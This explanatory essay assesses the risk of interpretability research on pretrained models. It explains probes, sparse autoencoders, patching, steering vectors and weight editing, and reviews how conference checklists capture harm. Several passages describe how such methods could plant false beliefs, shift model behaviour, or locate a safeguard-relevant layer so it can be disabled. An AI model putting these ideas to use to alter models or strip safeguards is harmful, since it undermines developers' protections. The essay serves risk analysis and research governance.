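# Risk assessment for interpretability studies of pretrained models: why analysis-only work is usually judged low risk

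## What interpretability studies do to a model

Interpretability research examines how a model works inside, not only what it outputs. The field exists because nobody writes a modern model's abilities by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers want to understand these mechanisms so they can catch dangerous behaviour early, predict what a model will do in untested situations, and repair models, but also out of scientific curiosity.

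Many interpretability studies use a model that somebody else has trained and made public. When conferences ask whether the work could cause harm, many authors answer that it could not, because they only analysed the model. They may well be right, but interpretability studies vary in what they do. Some record numbers from the model, fit a small classifier to them and then discard them, while others release an altered copy of the model on a public server.

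### Weights, activations and access

A pretrained model has already been trained, usually by someone other than the researchers studying it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does and stay the same from one input to the next. While processing an input, the model also computes internal numbers called activations, which vary with the input and are lost when the run ends unless someone records them.

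Most of the models in question are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model that researchers still like to experiment on, has 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next roughly like this:

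h(new) = h(old) + attention + MLP

Here h is the list for a token. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's list separately. The plus signs mean that each layer adds its contribution to a running total and leaves earlier contributions in place, so anyone who can access that total can read from it or add to it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring complete weights, the tokenizer that splits up the text, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) requires only that the weights be publicly downloadable. Both definitions let the developer keep the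 training data and training pipeline private, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term for most models that people call open source.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses, nobody can recall them afterwards, and malicious users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones in capability. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model already has full access to it, so any estimate of the harm that a further paper adds has to use that access as its baseline.

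White-box access is a different idea, though people confuse the two. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends in questions and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities behind each word. White-box access gives full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, which means to continue training it on new data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines the levels differently. It counts the training data and training configuration as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for someone who has the logs and system prompts of a deployed model but none of its internals. For interpretability, it is more useful to define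 white-box access narrowly, as the ability to read or change a model's weights and activations.

An open-weight model gives everyone white-box access, but outsiders can sometimes do interpretability on a closed model too. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements in which a company keeps the weights to itself but offers some grey-box and white-box tools through an online interface. This is still unusual; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current outside evaluations. An interpretability study of a closed model cannot rely on the argument that everyone already has the weights.

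Something has dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use" because a method that corrects a false belief in a model can just as readily plant one. They do not conclude that the research should be restricted, since openness also lets outsiders check results and find failures. If dual use is inherent in the techniques, as they argue, it cannot distinguish a worrying study from a harmless one, so a risk assessment has to consider what the study did.

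### From reading to retraining

The lightest touch is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers the language of a text. She feeds it a thousand French sentences and a thousand English ones, records the activations at the last token in some middle layer, and fits a logistic regression:

p(French) = σ(w·h + b)

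The probe multiplies each number in the list h by a separate weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability. If the probe then correctly classifies sentences it was not trained on, the activations contained the information.

A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information. A complicated probe may compute the property from incidental clues, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes, along with a baseline probe trained on random representations. The model itself has only processed two thousand sentences, as it would for any user.

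A probe requires a question in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is for the researcher who does not know yet what there is to find. Looking at single neurons tends to disappoint, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual hypothesis is that models pack more features into their activations than there are dimensions, so that the features overlap. An SAE is an auxiliary network that tries to pull them apart. Its encoder turns the list h into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder D rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

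‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. With GPT-2 small's 768 numbers and an eightfold expansion, z has 6,144 entries. In a common variant the researcher simply fixes how many of them may be active at once, often somewhere between 32 and 150. People (or another language model) then look at the inputs on which a given entry is largest and write a label. This one responds to days of the week, say.

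The feature labels are guesses, and Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without capturing how the model computes them. It matters for risk that training the SAE leaves the weights of the model under study unchanged but creates a new set of weights. Each column of the SAE's decoder is a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers have already published SAEs for several language models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

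Neither tool shows by itself what causes an answer. To find that out someone has to interfere, and the standard way is activation patching: run the model twice on slightly different inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, do this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Alice gave Bob a book. Bob thanked", where the fitting next word is "Alice". The clean run uses the sentence as it stands. The corrupted run uses a version with, for example, one of the names replaced, so that the model loses track. Then they take a single spot, meaning one layer at one token position, put the clean activation there during the corrupted run, and compute

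effect = score(corrupted run with the patch) − score(corrupted run)

The score is the logit of the right name, the raw number that the model later converts into a probability. A large positive effect means that the layer and token position being tested carry information the answer depends on. Repeating the procedure over 12 layers and 11 token positions gives a map of these effects, which are concentrated in layers 5 to 10. For the replaced name, the map's colour scale runs to about 3.2 logits. If the scores of all other words did not change, a rise of that size would multiply the odds of the right name by about 25.

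Patching can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, or replace an activation with zero or an average. These interventions don't change the weights or the model saved on disk. They use hooks, which are bits of code that intercept a layer's output before it reaches the next layer. The paper also gives reason for caution about how much such maps establish. A classifier that saw only the wording of the prompts told two of the corruptions apart perfectly, matching the best features derived from patching.

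Patching borrows its activations from a real run. In steering, the researcher adds a direction that she has constructed:

h(steered) = h + αv

The vector v has as many entries as h, and α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v as a difference of means. For example, they might average the activations over a hundred formal letters and subtract the average over a hundred casual ones. Adding the result at a middle layer while the model writes makes its letters more formal. Barez and colleagues report that such vectors often stop working on tasks that differ somewhat from the examples used to compute them. They also mention that the weight vector w of a trained linear probe can serve as v, so the French detector described above might also make the model drift into French.

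Steering in an experiment ends with the run, but the steering vector v can also be saved into the model's weights. In the classic transformer, each MLP's last step is to add a fixed list of numbers, its bias b, at every token. If someone replaces b with b + αv, where α sets the steering strength, and saves the file, the model will be steered at every token in every later session. In GPT-2 small, this overwrites 768 numbers.

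That would already be weight editing, which changes a model's weights directly and lastingly, without ordinary retraining. The best-known method, ROME, dates from 2022. Say somebody wants a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. The method begins with a form of patching. It adds noise to the question until the model no longer finds "Paris", restores the clean activation of one MLP at a time, and picks the layer where this brings "Paris" back most strongly. There it changes a single matrix W:

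W(new) = W + u kᵀ

The added term is a rank-one matrix built from two vectors, u and k. For an input x, the output becomes Wx + u(k·x). The output stays the same if x has no overlap with k, but shifts in the direction u if x looks like the vector for "Eiffel Tower". In practice, early methods of this kind substantially damaged the model's general abilities. Newer ones such as AlphaEdit have largely reduced this damage, according to Barez and colleagues.

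The deepest intervention is to use interpretability signals in training. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, and researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. For example, a shop that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails may want to avoid teaching it to flatter. Before training, the shop can measure how far each email points along the flattery vector and remove the worst ones. During training, it can track the model's movement along the vector, which Barez and colleagues report correlates strongly with the personality changes that fine-tuning causes. It can also steer along the vector during training to limit how much of the trait the model acquires. Another technique, gradient routing, constrains which weights may learn a chosen concept, so that later interventions can target those weights. Barez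 and colleagues know of no published system that runs the whole cycle of monitoring, intervening and checking again at scale, but even the shop's modest version would produce a new model, potentially with every weight changed.

### What counts as analysis-only

An analysis-only study meets three conditions:

- Weights: it makes no lasting change to the model's weights.
- Release: it publishes no file that runs as a model or alters one.
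- Data: it exposes no personal or hazardous data that people could not already get.

The weights condition does less than one might think. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model works on a copy. She can retrain it into gibberish and everyone else's copy, including the one on the developer's page, stays as it was. What the condition picks out is that an altered model now exists somewhere, which its makers could lose control of or decide to upload. The data condition is separate from both of the others. A study that tests a probe on sentences from Wikipedia meets it. A study that writes a fresh set of dangerous chemistry questions, with answers, and publishes them as test prompts does not, even if the authors never looked at a single activation. (Stored activations are an awkward case, since they can give away something about the text that produced them.)

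Most of the difficult examples concern release.

A study that steers a model only inside an experiment is analysis-only. For example, researchers might compute the formality vector, add it, count how often the model writes "Dear Sir or Madam", report the count and delete the vector. Readers who learn from the study that steering works here may repeat it, but this risk comes from publishing a finding and applies equally to a map of patching effects or the accuracy of a probe. The release condition is meant for things that work as released. Findings can also do harm, and a study's text is part of its released materials, so a study can meet all three conditions and still publish something that others misuse.

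A study that releases SAE checkpoints is harder to classify. An SAE writes no text; it takes a list of numbers and returns almost the same list. But each decoder column can act as a steering vector, and if the labels are published too, a dictionary with 6,144 entries is a labelled catalogue of 6,144 candidate directions. Some will have little effect, but anyone can try them without further training. The stricter reading is therefore better, and the study should not count as analysis-only, because an SAE checkpoint is a file that can alter a model. This does not by itself make the checkpoint dangerous, since a feature may represent something as harmless as days of the week, but the researchers have to examine the dictionary and report what it contains. The same applies to the weights of a linear probe, for the reason given above. Researchers who release a French detector will find this pedantic,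 but they can meet the requirement in one sentence.

A study that prints its vector in a table fails the release condition just as it would if it uploaded the vector. For GPT-2 small, the table needs 768 numbers, or 64 rows of twelve, which fit on a page or two of an appendix. A person could copy them out in about half an hour, and a program could do it easily. "File" in the release condition therefore has to refer to content, whatever the format. Rounding the numbers to two or three digits would probably not change the result, because the vector's effect depends on its overall direction. A chart of how strongly the vector acted in each layer is fine, since nobody can rebuild 768 numbers from twelve bars.

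The hardest case for the definition is a study that releases only code which regenerates the vector. If the repository contains the formal letters, the casual letters and a script, anyone with the model can run the script to get the vector by computing two averages and a subtraction, so this should count as a release. Code that computes a difference of means over whatever examples the user supplies does not contain this vector, and the field has had that general method for years. Cases in between depend on how much work the code saves the user. Finding a vector that works usually takes a search over layers and token positions, and a script that specifies the best layer gives the user the result of that search. Persona vectors are a harder case still, because the code needs only a sentence describing the trait, so a tool published as "code only" can produce vectors for traits its developers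 never thought of.

A release is better judged by how much research a stranger would still have to do to change the model's behavior than by whether the repository contains the vector. If the answer is none, the authors have released something that alters a model. If the stranger would have to collect examples, search the layers and check that the result works, the authors have released a method. This is a matter of degree, and sensible reviewers will disagree about some scripts.

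One kind of interpretability study looks analysis-only but does not qualify, because it trains a new model. In these studies, researchers fine-tune a language model to describe in words what another model's activations contain. Barez and colleagues note that this explainer model usually starts as a copy of the model under study, since that tends to work better than starting from a different one. The studied model stays unchanged, but the explainer's weights are altered, so uploading it means publishing a new model.

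### Intervention and release are separate questions

The grid below sorts the examples by what the authors did to the model and what they shared with other people, since the two can vary independently. All of the examples are assumed to meet the data condition.

| What happens to the studied model | Text and results only | A vector, probe or SAE, or code that regenerates one | A complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
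| Authors read activations | Accuracy of the French probe: analysis-only | Probe weights or SAE checkpoint: not analysis-only | Explainer model made from a copy: not analysis-only |
| Authors change activations during a run | Patching map, or formality steering inside an experiment: analysis-only | Formality vector as upload, table or script: not analysis-only | Copy with the vector saved into its bias: not analysis-only |
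| Authors change weights | Eiffel Tower edit on a private copy: not analysis-only | The two vectors that make up the edit: not analysis-only | Edited or fine-tuned model: not analysis-only |

The private Eiffel Tower edit is slightly hard to place in the grid. If the authors undo the edit before the program ends, the change does not last, and the study is in practice no different from steering. If they save the edited copy, the study fails the weights condition, even though nobody outside the lab has received anything they could run. By contrast, the explainer model's authors only read from the studied model, but anyone can now download a language model that did not exist before.

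Authors who defend their work tend to cite the rows, noting that the weights were frozen and the interventions were temporary. These facts are worth reporting, but for an open-weight model they are little evidence of low risk, because anyone who wanted to change the weights could already do so. The columns show what the study has given that person to work with.

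## What conference forms ask and how authors answer

Researchers mostly record their judgement of risk because a conference requires it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has every author complete a checklist with questions about societal impact and about releasing risky models, and it publishes the answers with the paper. The usual answer is that there is little or no risk, but even a truthful answer is evidence only about the risks NeurIPS asked about.

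### From an impact statement to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS required every submission to include a broader impact statement, which didn't count towards the page limit. Authors who saw nothing to discuss could use the stock sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and designated ethics reviewers then examined it. Most submissions had a statement of about 100 words, according to the program chairs' count cited in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

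The separate statement lasted a year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the next program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), wrote that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. They replaced the statement with a checklist built into the paper template. They wanted to burden authors as little as possible and told them they could mark some questions "n/a" with little extra work.

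The change also meant that from 2021 any discussion of harm had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. The checklist did not count toward the limit, so an author with nine full pages of results had a mild reason to prefer a one-line checklist answer. That reason is weaker now because NeurIPS (2026) lets authors put the discussion in the supplementary material.

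The organisers have tightened the form in some ways since 2021. That year, authors could choose whether to justify their answers and, if their paper was accepted, whether to publish the checklist. By 2026 both were standard. In the instructions that *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reprints, the organisers ask for one or two sentences of justification even for an N/A answer, and warn that they will reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing.

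### What the 2026 items cover

Five of the sixteen items concern harm. The interpretability paper *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) reprints them with the official guidelines, in which N/A has a different meaning for each item.

| Item | What authors report | Official meaning of N/A |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Code of ethics | Whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS code | The authors have not reviewed the code |
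| 10. Broader impacts | Whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society | The work has no societal impact |
| 11. Safeguards | Whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse | The paper "poses no such risks" |
| 12. Licences | Whether the paper credits the owners of existing code, data and models and respects their terms | The paper uses no existing assets |
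| 13. New assets | Whether the authors document the new assets that they introduce | The paper releases no new assets |

The general instructions let N/A stand for "Not Available" as well as "Not Applicable", so the same answer can mean that the work is harmless, that the authors haven't looked, or that they lack the information. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) answers NA on the code of ethics and explains that there are no deviations to report. Under the official definition, that answer means its authors haven't reviewed the code, which is almost certainly not what they meant. Anyone who counts N/A answers without reading the justifications will misclassify some of them.

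In the safeguards item, NeurIPS asks about the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, and gives pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples. An author who answers N/A claims only to be releasing nothing of that kind. Suppose a study finds that one layer of a public model is mainly responsible for recognising dangerous requests, and reports the layer's number. N/A is the correct answer because the study releases no model or dataset, even if the number could help someone disable that recognition.

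That leaves the broader-impacts item for reporting harmful findings, and NeurIPS sets a high bar there. It expects many papers to be foundational research with no tie to any application, and asks authors to point out a harm if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, authors can reasonably mention deepfakes if their paper improves the quality of generated images, but they need not mention that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster.

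Interpretability work falls on both sides of this line. A better way to train sparse autoencoders is similar to the generic optimiser, because its use depends on which features somebody later looks for. A published vector that makes a particular model write more persuasive lies is much closer to the image generator. Most papers are somewhere between these examples, and the guidelines let authors decide how direct a path has to be.

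NeurIPS also asks authors to consider harms that could arise when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when somebody misuses it. For interpretability, the harm from wrong results is easy to overlook because it is indirect. An auditor who trusts a tool's incorrect results may approve a model that she should have held back.

The licence and new-assets items apply to many interpretability papers, since researchers build on other people's models and often release code or sparse autoencoders, but both items concern documentation. An author who uploads a set of steering vectors satisfies the new-assets item by describing how she made them, their licence and their limitations. The item does not require her to consider what others could do with them.

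The code of ethics is broader than any of these items. In it, NeurIPS asks researchers to consider foreseeable misuse of their technology and expects anyone who exposes a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. That could cover a finding about how to disable a safeguard, even if the authors release no files. But authors address the whole code in a single checklist answer, usually Yes followed by a sentence.

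By default, little happens after authors answer. Under the 2026 handbook, a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and reviewers should reward authors for being open about possible harm. Ethics reviewers see only the papers that a reviewer or area chair has flagged. They can comment but not reject. Program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but they reserve this for extreme cases. A low-risk answer in a published checklist is therefore weaker evidence than an independent assessment, because it shows only that the authors judged the study low risk and that nobody in the process objected strongly enough to stop it.

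### The ACL form casts a wider net

Researchers who study language models also publish at language processing conferences, many of which take submissions through a shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review. The service based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist but phrased the main question more broadly: "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" This question covers risks from a paper's findings as well as from any files it releases.

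In its guidelines on that question, ACL also expects many papers to be foundational and leaves the decision to the author. However, it encourages authors to discuss risks wherever they see a path to an application, even an indirect one. The guidelines include questions about whether the research contributes to overgeneralisation and whether it might benefit some people while harming others. An interpretability author who writes that her work has no direct path to deployment gives a reason that NeurIPS recognises, but she only partly answers the ACL question, because her work could still pose a real risk indirectly.

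The ACL form also asks about data in more detail, including how authors checked for text that identifies individuals and whether anything they made from research-only data will stay in research. Stored activations computed from research-only text would arguably fall under the second question, though the form does not mention activations.

These answers used to be visible only during review. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers announced that they would publish the completed checklists of accepted papers, starting with that year's EMNLP, a large language-processing conference, and then at later ACL conferences. Authors already risked rejection for misleading answers, and the organisers hoped they would think harder if they knew everyone could read what they wrote.

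### What authors of interpretability papers wrote in 2026

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) do almost pure analysis in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They trained probes for twelve properties of text, such as a word's part of speech, on two small public models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 saved stages of training. They then measured how sensitive each model's prediction error was to the directions the probes found. For most properties, this sensitivity first peaked before the probe's score rose fastest (11 of the 12 in the smaller model and 9 in the larger). They release code but no model or dataset. They answer N/A on both broader impacts and safeguards, explaining that the work is foundational, uses public models and has "no direct path to deployment".

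van der Ben and colleagues also answer N/A twice. They studied the automated method by which researchers grade SAE features: one language model writes a label for a feature, and another grades the label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Their checklist describes this as a methodological study that "introduces no new models or deployment systems". They did train a new sparse autoencoder, on the model Apertus-8B, and withheld the link only to keep the submission anonymous. "No new models" is true if a model means something that writes text. It is less clear if, as the strict definition of analysis-only work requires, one also counts files that can alter a model.

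Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) give the briefest answers, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They designed an SAE that represents a concept by a group of directions instead of a single one, which suits concepts such as the months of the year, whose activations form a ring. They answer the broader impacts question with "We don't think the work has a broader societal impact" and the safeguards question with "Our model is not high risk of misuse." The guidelines ask authors who answer N/A on broader impacts to explain why the work has no such impact. Dalili and Mahdavi only repeat that it has none, so a reader can't check their judgement, though it may be right.

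Other authors tick Yes and reach a similar conclusion. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They "do not foresee direct negative societal impacts" because, they say, the method runs on models that are already public and enables no new harmful use. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared hundreds of SAEs and call the negative impact of their work "minimal". They upload checkpoints of the SAEs they trained themselves, but answer N/A on safeguards because, they say, these files belong to small- and medium-scale models and have "no demonstrated dual-use risk".

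In all five papers, the authors conclude that their work does no appreciable harm. They differ mainly in whether they think saying so counts as a discussion of broader impacts, so the choice between Yes and N/A tells the reader very little, and the reasons they give are more informative.

| Reason for low risk | Papers that give it |
|---|---|
| No new model or dataset, or none with a high risk of misuse | van der Ben and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues; Zhang and Wang |
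| The models studied were already public | Wang and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues; Zhang and Wang |
| No direct path to deployment or harm | van der Ben and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues |
| No personal data collected | Wang and colleagues |
| The models studied are small or medium-sized | Zhang and Wang |
| No separate reason | Dalili and Mahdavi |

Some of these reasons closely follow the form's wording. "No direct path" comes from the guidelines on broader impacts, and "no new high-risk model or scraped dataset" comes from the safeguards item. People naturally reuse a question's wording when they answer it, so this is no sign of bad faith. But because the authors all used the same template, agreement among the papers is weaker evidence than it looks.

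Authors usually mention the lack of personal data under the code of ethics instead, as Wang and colleagues do. The guidelines don't mention model size; Zhang and Wang add that argument themselves. It is also the only reason in the table that would no longer apply if someone repeated the study on a much larger public model.

### Authors who do name a risk

Other interpretability papers from the same year report a possible harm, sometimes for very similar work. *RAPTOR* (February 2026) presents a way of fitting linear probes and tests them for both analysis and steering. It answers Yes on broader impacts, because people could use the same ability to "manipulate model behavior or amplify undesirable concepts". It recommends running task-specific safety evaluations before deploying the method.

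This risk is not unique to *RAPTOR*. Dalili and Mahdavi show that moving an activation along a curve that represents age makes Mistral-7B favour the word "senior" over "child", and Zeng and colleagues steer their model with SAE features. Neither checklist mentions manipulation. Perhaps those authors thought the ability too familiar to mention. That is a fair argument about marginal risk, which is the harm expected with a publication minus the harm expected without it, but it would apply to *RAPTOR* too. The authors' habits seem to explain the difference in these answers at least as well as their methods do.

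*Residual Stream Analysis* says that adversaries might exploit its diagnostic methods and suggests ways to reduce this risk. *Shattered Compositionality*, a January 2026 paper on how transformers learn arithmetic, instead warns that readers might overgeneralise from its findings or draw conclusions about deployment that the evidence does not support.

Wrong conclusions deserve more attention than most of the checklists give them, as results from van der Ben and colleagues show. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these choices caused more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. For one of the four scoring methods, on the smaller of their two models, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. With three of the four methods,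 the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

Anyone who uses such a ranking to pick features for monitoring a model for deception is choosing almost at random. Van der Ben and colleagues reduce that danger by exposing it, so their N/A is reasonable. But the same item also applied to the papers whose scores they question, and the harms NeurIPS asks authors to consider include those from a tool that gives wrong results.

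The guidelines let authors answer N/A on broader impacts even when they acknowledge risks. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), which is not a study of pretrained models, offers a diagnostic for understanding how networks train. Its authors answer N/A, but grant that the method could speed up the development of neural networks and so shares "the many risks of advancing AI". They justify the answer on the grounds that none of those risks is specific to their work. The guidelines exempt generic optimisers for the same reason, so a thousand papers could each speed up AI a little and all correctly answer N/A.

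These nine papers are examples, not a random sample. They can show which reasons authors give and how their answers to the same form differ, but not what share of interpretability papers claim to be harmless. The selection may overrepresent or underrepresent such claims.

### How informative such statements are

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences* and *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) both studied the free-text statements of 2020. The second gathered the statements from all NeurIPS papers of that year into a public dataset, added the authors' institutions, locations and subject areas, and analysed which themes the authors raised and how positively they discussed them. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The other authors tended to discuss benefits more than harms, and often raised privacy, fairness, robustness and safety.

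The 10% is close to the program chairs' count, in which about 9% of submissions had no statement. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the chairs counted submissions and the dataset covers published papers, which had to include a statement in the final version. Still, requiring the section does not seem to have made everyone write about consequences, since some authors complied by writing that the question did not apply to them.

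It is hard to say how far these findings apply to 2026. The checklist makes opting out easier because N/A is now an official answer, but also harder because authors have to justify it. Both studies cover machine learning as a whole, including many pure theory papers, so the rate of opting out may well differ among researchers who study the internals of language models. The tendency to emphasize good news seems more likely to persist, because authors are describing their own work to people who will decide whether to publish it. A promise to reward candour gives them limited reassurance when they can't tell which reviewers will keep it.

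These counts also cannot show whether the authors judged the risks correctly. A paper may be harmless even though it opts out of the question, or may thoughtfully describe a misuse that never happens. Checking would require following the papers for several years to see who used them and for what.

### Why ethics boards seldom get involved

University ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards, don't settle the question of risk for analysis-only work because they exist to protect the people on whom researchers experiment. Under the NeurIPS code, researchers go through their institution's process when a study involves direct interaction between human participants and either the researchers or a technical system. A researcher who runs two thousand sentences through a downloaded model has no human participants.

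All five papers in the table of reasons answer N/A on ethics boards. Only *ScopeSAE* comes close to human-subjects research, because it had people check the interpretability ratings that GPT-4o produced. Zeng and colleagues classify this as a small internal verification, not research on human subjects. If they had hired a hundred strangers online to rate feature labels, NeurIPS would have expected them to disclose the instructions and pay at least the local minimum wage, and an ethics board might have wanted to review the plan.

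Even then, the board would have been protecting the raters. ACL Rolling Review warns authors that approval from an ethics board does not excuse them from discussing how their work might affect society.

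## The argument for low risk, premise by premise

The reasons that authors give on conference forms fit together into one argument, though few authors write it out:

1. Anyone who could use the finding already has the model.
2. The study gives the model no new ability.
3. Anyone who wants to misuse the model has easier ways to do it.
4. Defenders gain at least as much from the study as attackers do.

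So the marginal risk is low, meaning that publishing adds little to the harm that would have happened anyway. The argument only concerns what the paper adds, so the model itself may still be dangerous.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) come close to making the full argument in an appendix to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, traces which parts of a model send which signals to one another while it processes a single prompt. They write that ACC++ requires white-box access, so it opens up no new attacks on closed models, and that it doesn't improve what a model can generate. They see one indirect danger, which is that somebody could use such findings to locate and alter a safety-relevant circuit in an open-weight model. But they judge that ACC++ doesn't materially advance this threat, which simpler attacks by weight editing and fine-tuning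 already dominate. They also call the benefits of interpretability research "largely defensive", which covers much of the claim about defenders.

### Putting marginal risk into numbers

A simple formula shows how much each premise contributes:

ΔR = h(N1·p1 − N0·p0)

N is the number of attempts at misuse over some period, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the expected harm from one success. The subscript 0 means the world without the publication, and 1 means the world with it. We then subtract from ΔR the harm that defenders avert because of the paper. p1 must be the chance of success before defenders respond, so that their work isn't counted twice.

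A figure like "a thousand attempts" means little without a time period, such as a year. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, likewise defines risk as expected harm over a specified time horizon.

All numbers in this table are invented, and the unit of harm is arbitrary.

| Invented case | h | Attempts | Chance of success | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better method: the finding improves an unreliable attack | 0.0001 | 1,000, unchanged | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.015 |
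| Saturated method: the attack nearly always worked already | 0.0001 | 1,000, unchanged | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.001 |
| Easier method: the attack improves and more people try it | 0.0001 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.195 |
| More harmful model: as "better method", but each success does ten times the harm | 0.001 | 1,000, unchanged | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 |

Authors like to mention easier attacks because these limit how much a paper could add to the risk. If attackers already succeed 95% of the time with a saturated method, a paper can raise their success rate by at most five percentage points.

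The easier method has the largest effect, and most of it comes from the additional attempts. If the chance of success had stayed at 0.30 while attempts rose to 5,000, ΔR would still have been 0.12, eight times the figure for the better method. Researchers can measure a success rate quickly, but they can hardly measure how many people will make an attempt because of a paper. A paper that reports only the change in success rate may therefore omit the larger term.

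Small percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the saturated case, if there were a million attempts instead of a thousand, there would be 10,000 additional successes and a ΔR of 1.

AI risk modelers have begun to fill in such formulas with numerical estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small business. An interpretability author has much less to work with, because nobody has a record of how people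 use a map of attention heads that is comparable to the years of evidence on ransomware. For most papers, the formula is therefore better for finding out which assumption the judgement depends on than for producing a credible estimate.

### The framework behind the term

Marginal risk became a standard term in debates about open-weight models largely because of *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It refers to the risk such models add beyond that from closed models and existing technology such as web search. For example, a language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds less risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

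Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The assessor first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and states her uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They add that these six are insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, though being incomplete doesn't make them wrong.

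They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk of automated discovery of software flaws to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and such images had already harmed people. The two judgements differ because they depend on the threat, even though nobody can recall the weights in either case.

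A paper doesn't have low marginal risk just because it is about interpretability. An author who never names a threat has skipped the step that all the others depend on. If a study locates the layer where a model recognises dangerous requests, the threat might be a person with some programming experience who wants instructions the model was trained to withhold. It is hard to think of any threat from a study of how GPT-2 small tracks names in a sentence.

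Kapoor and colleagues state that the framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for threats nobody has thought of. The same limits apply when an author is deciding whether to publish.

### "Anyone who could use the finding already has the model"

The premise that the model is already public is true for open-weight models, so studying one doesn't give anyone new access to it. The study can still provide new information. Someone who downloads a model gets billions of parameters without knowing which ones matter, and a paper may identify them.

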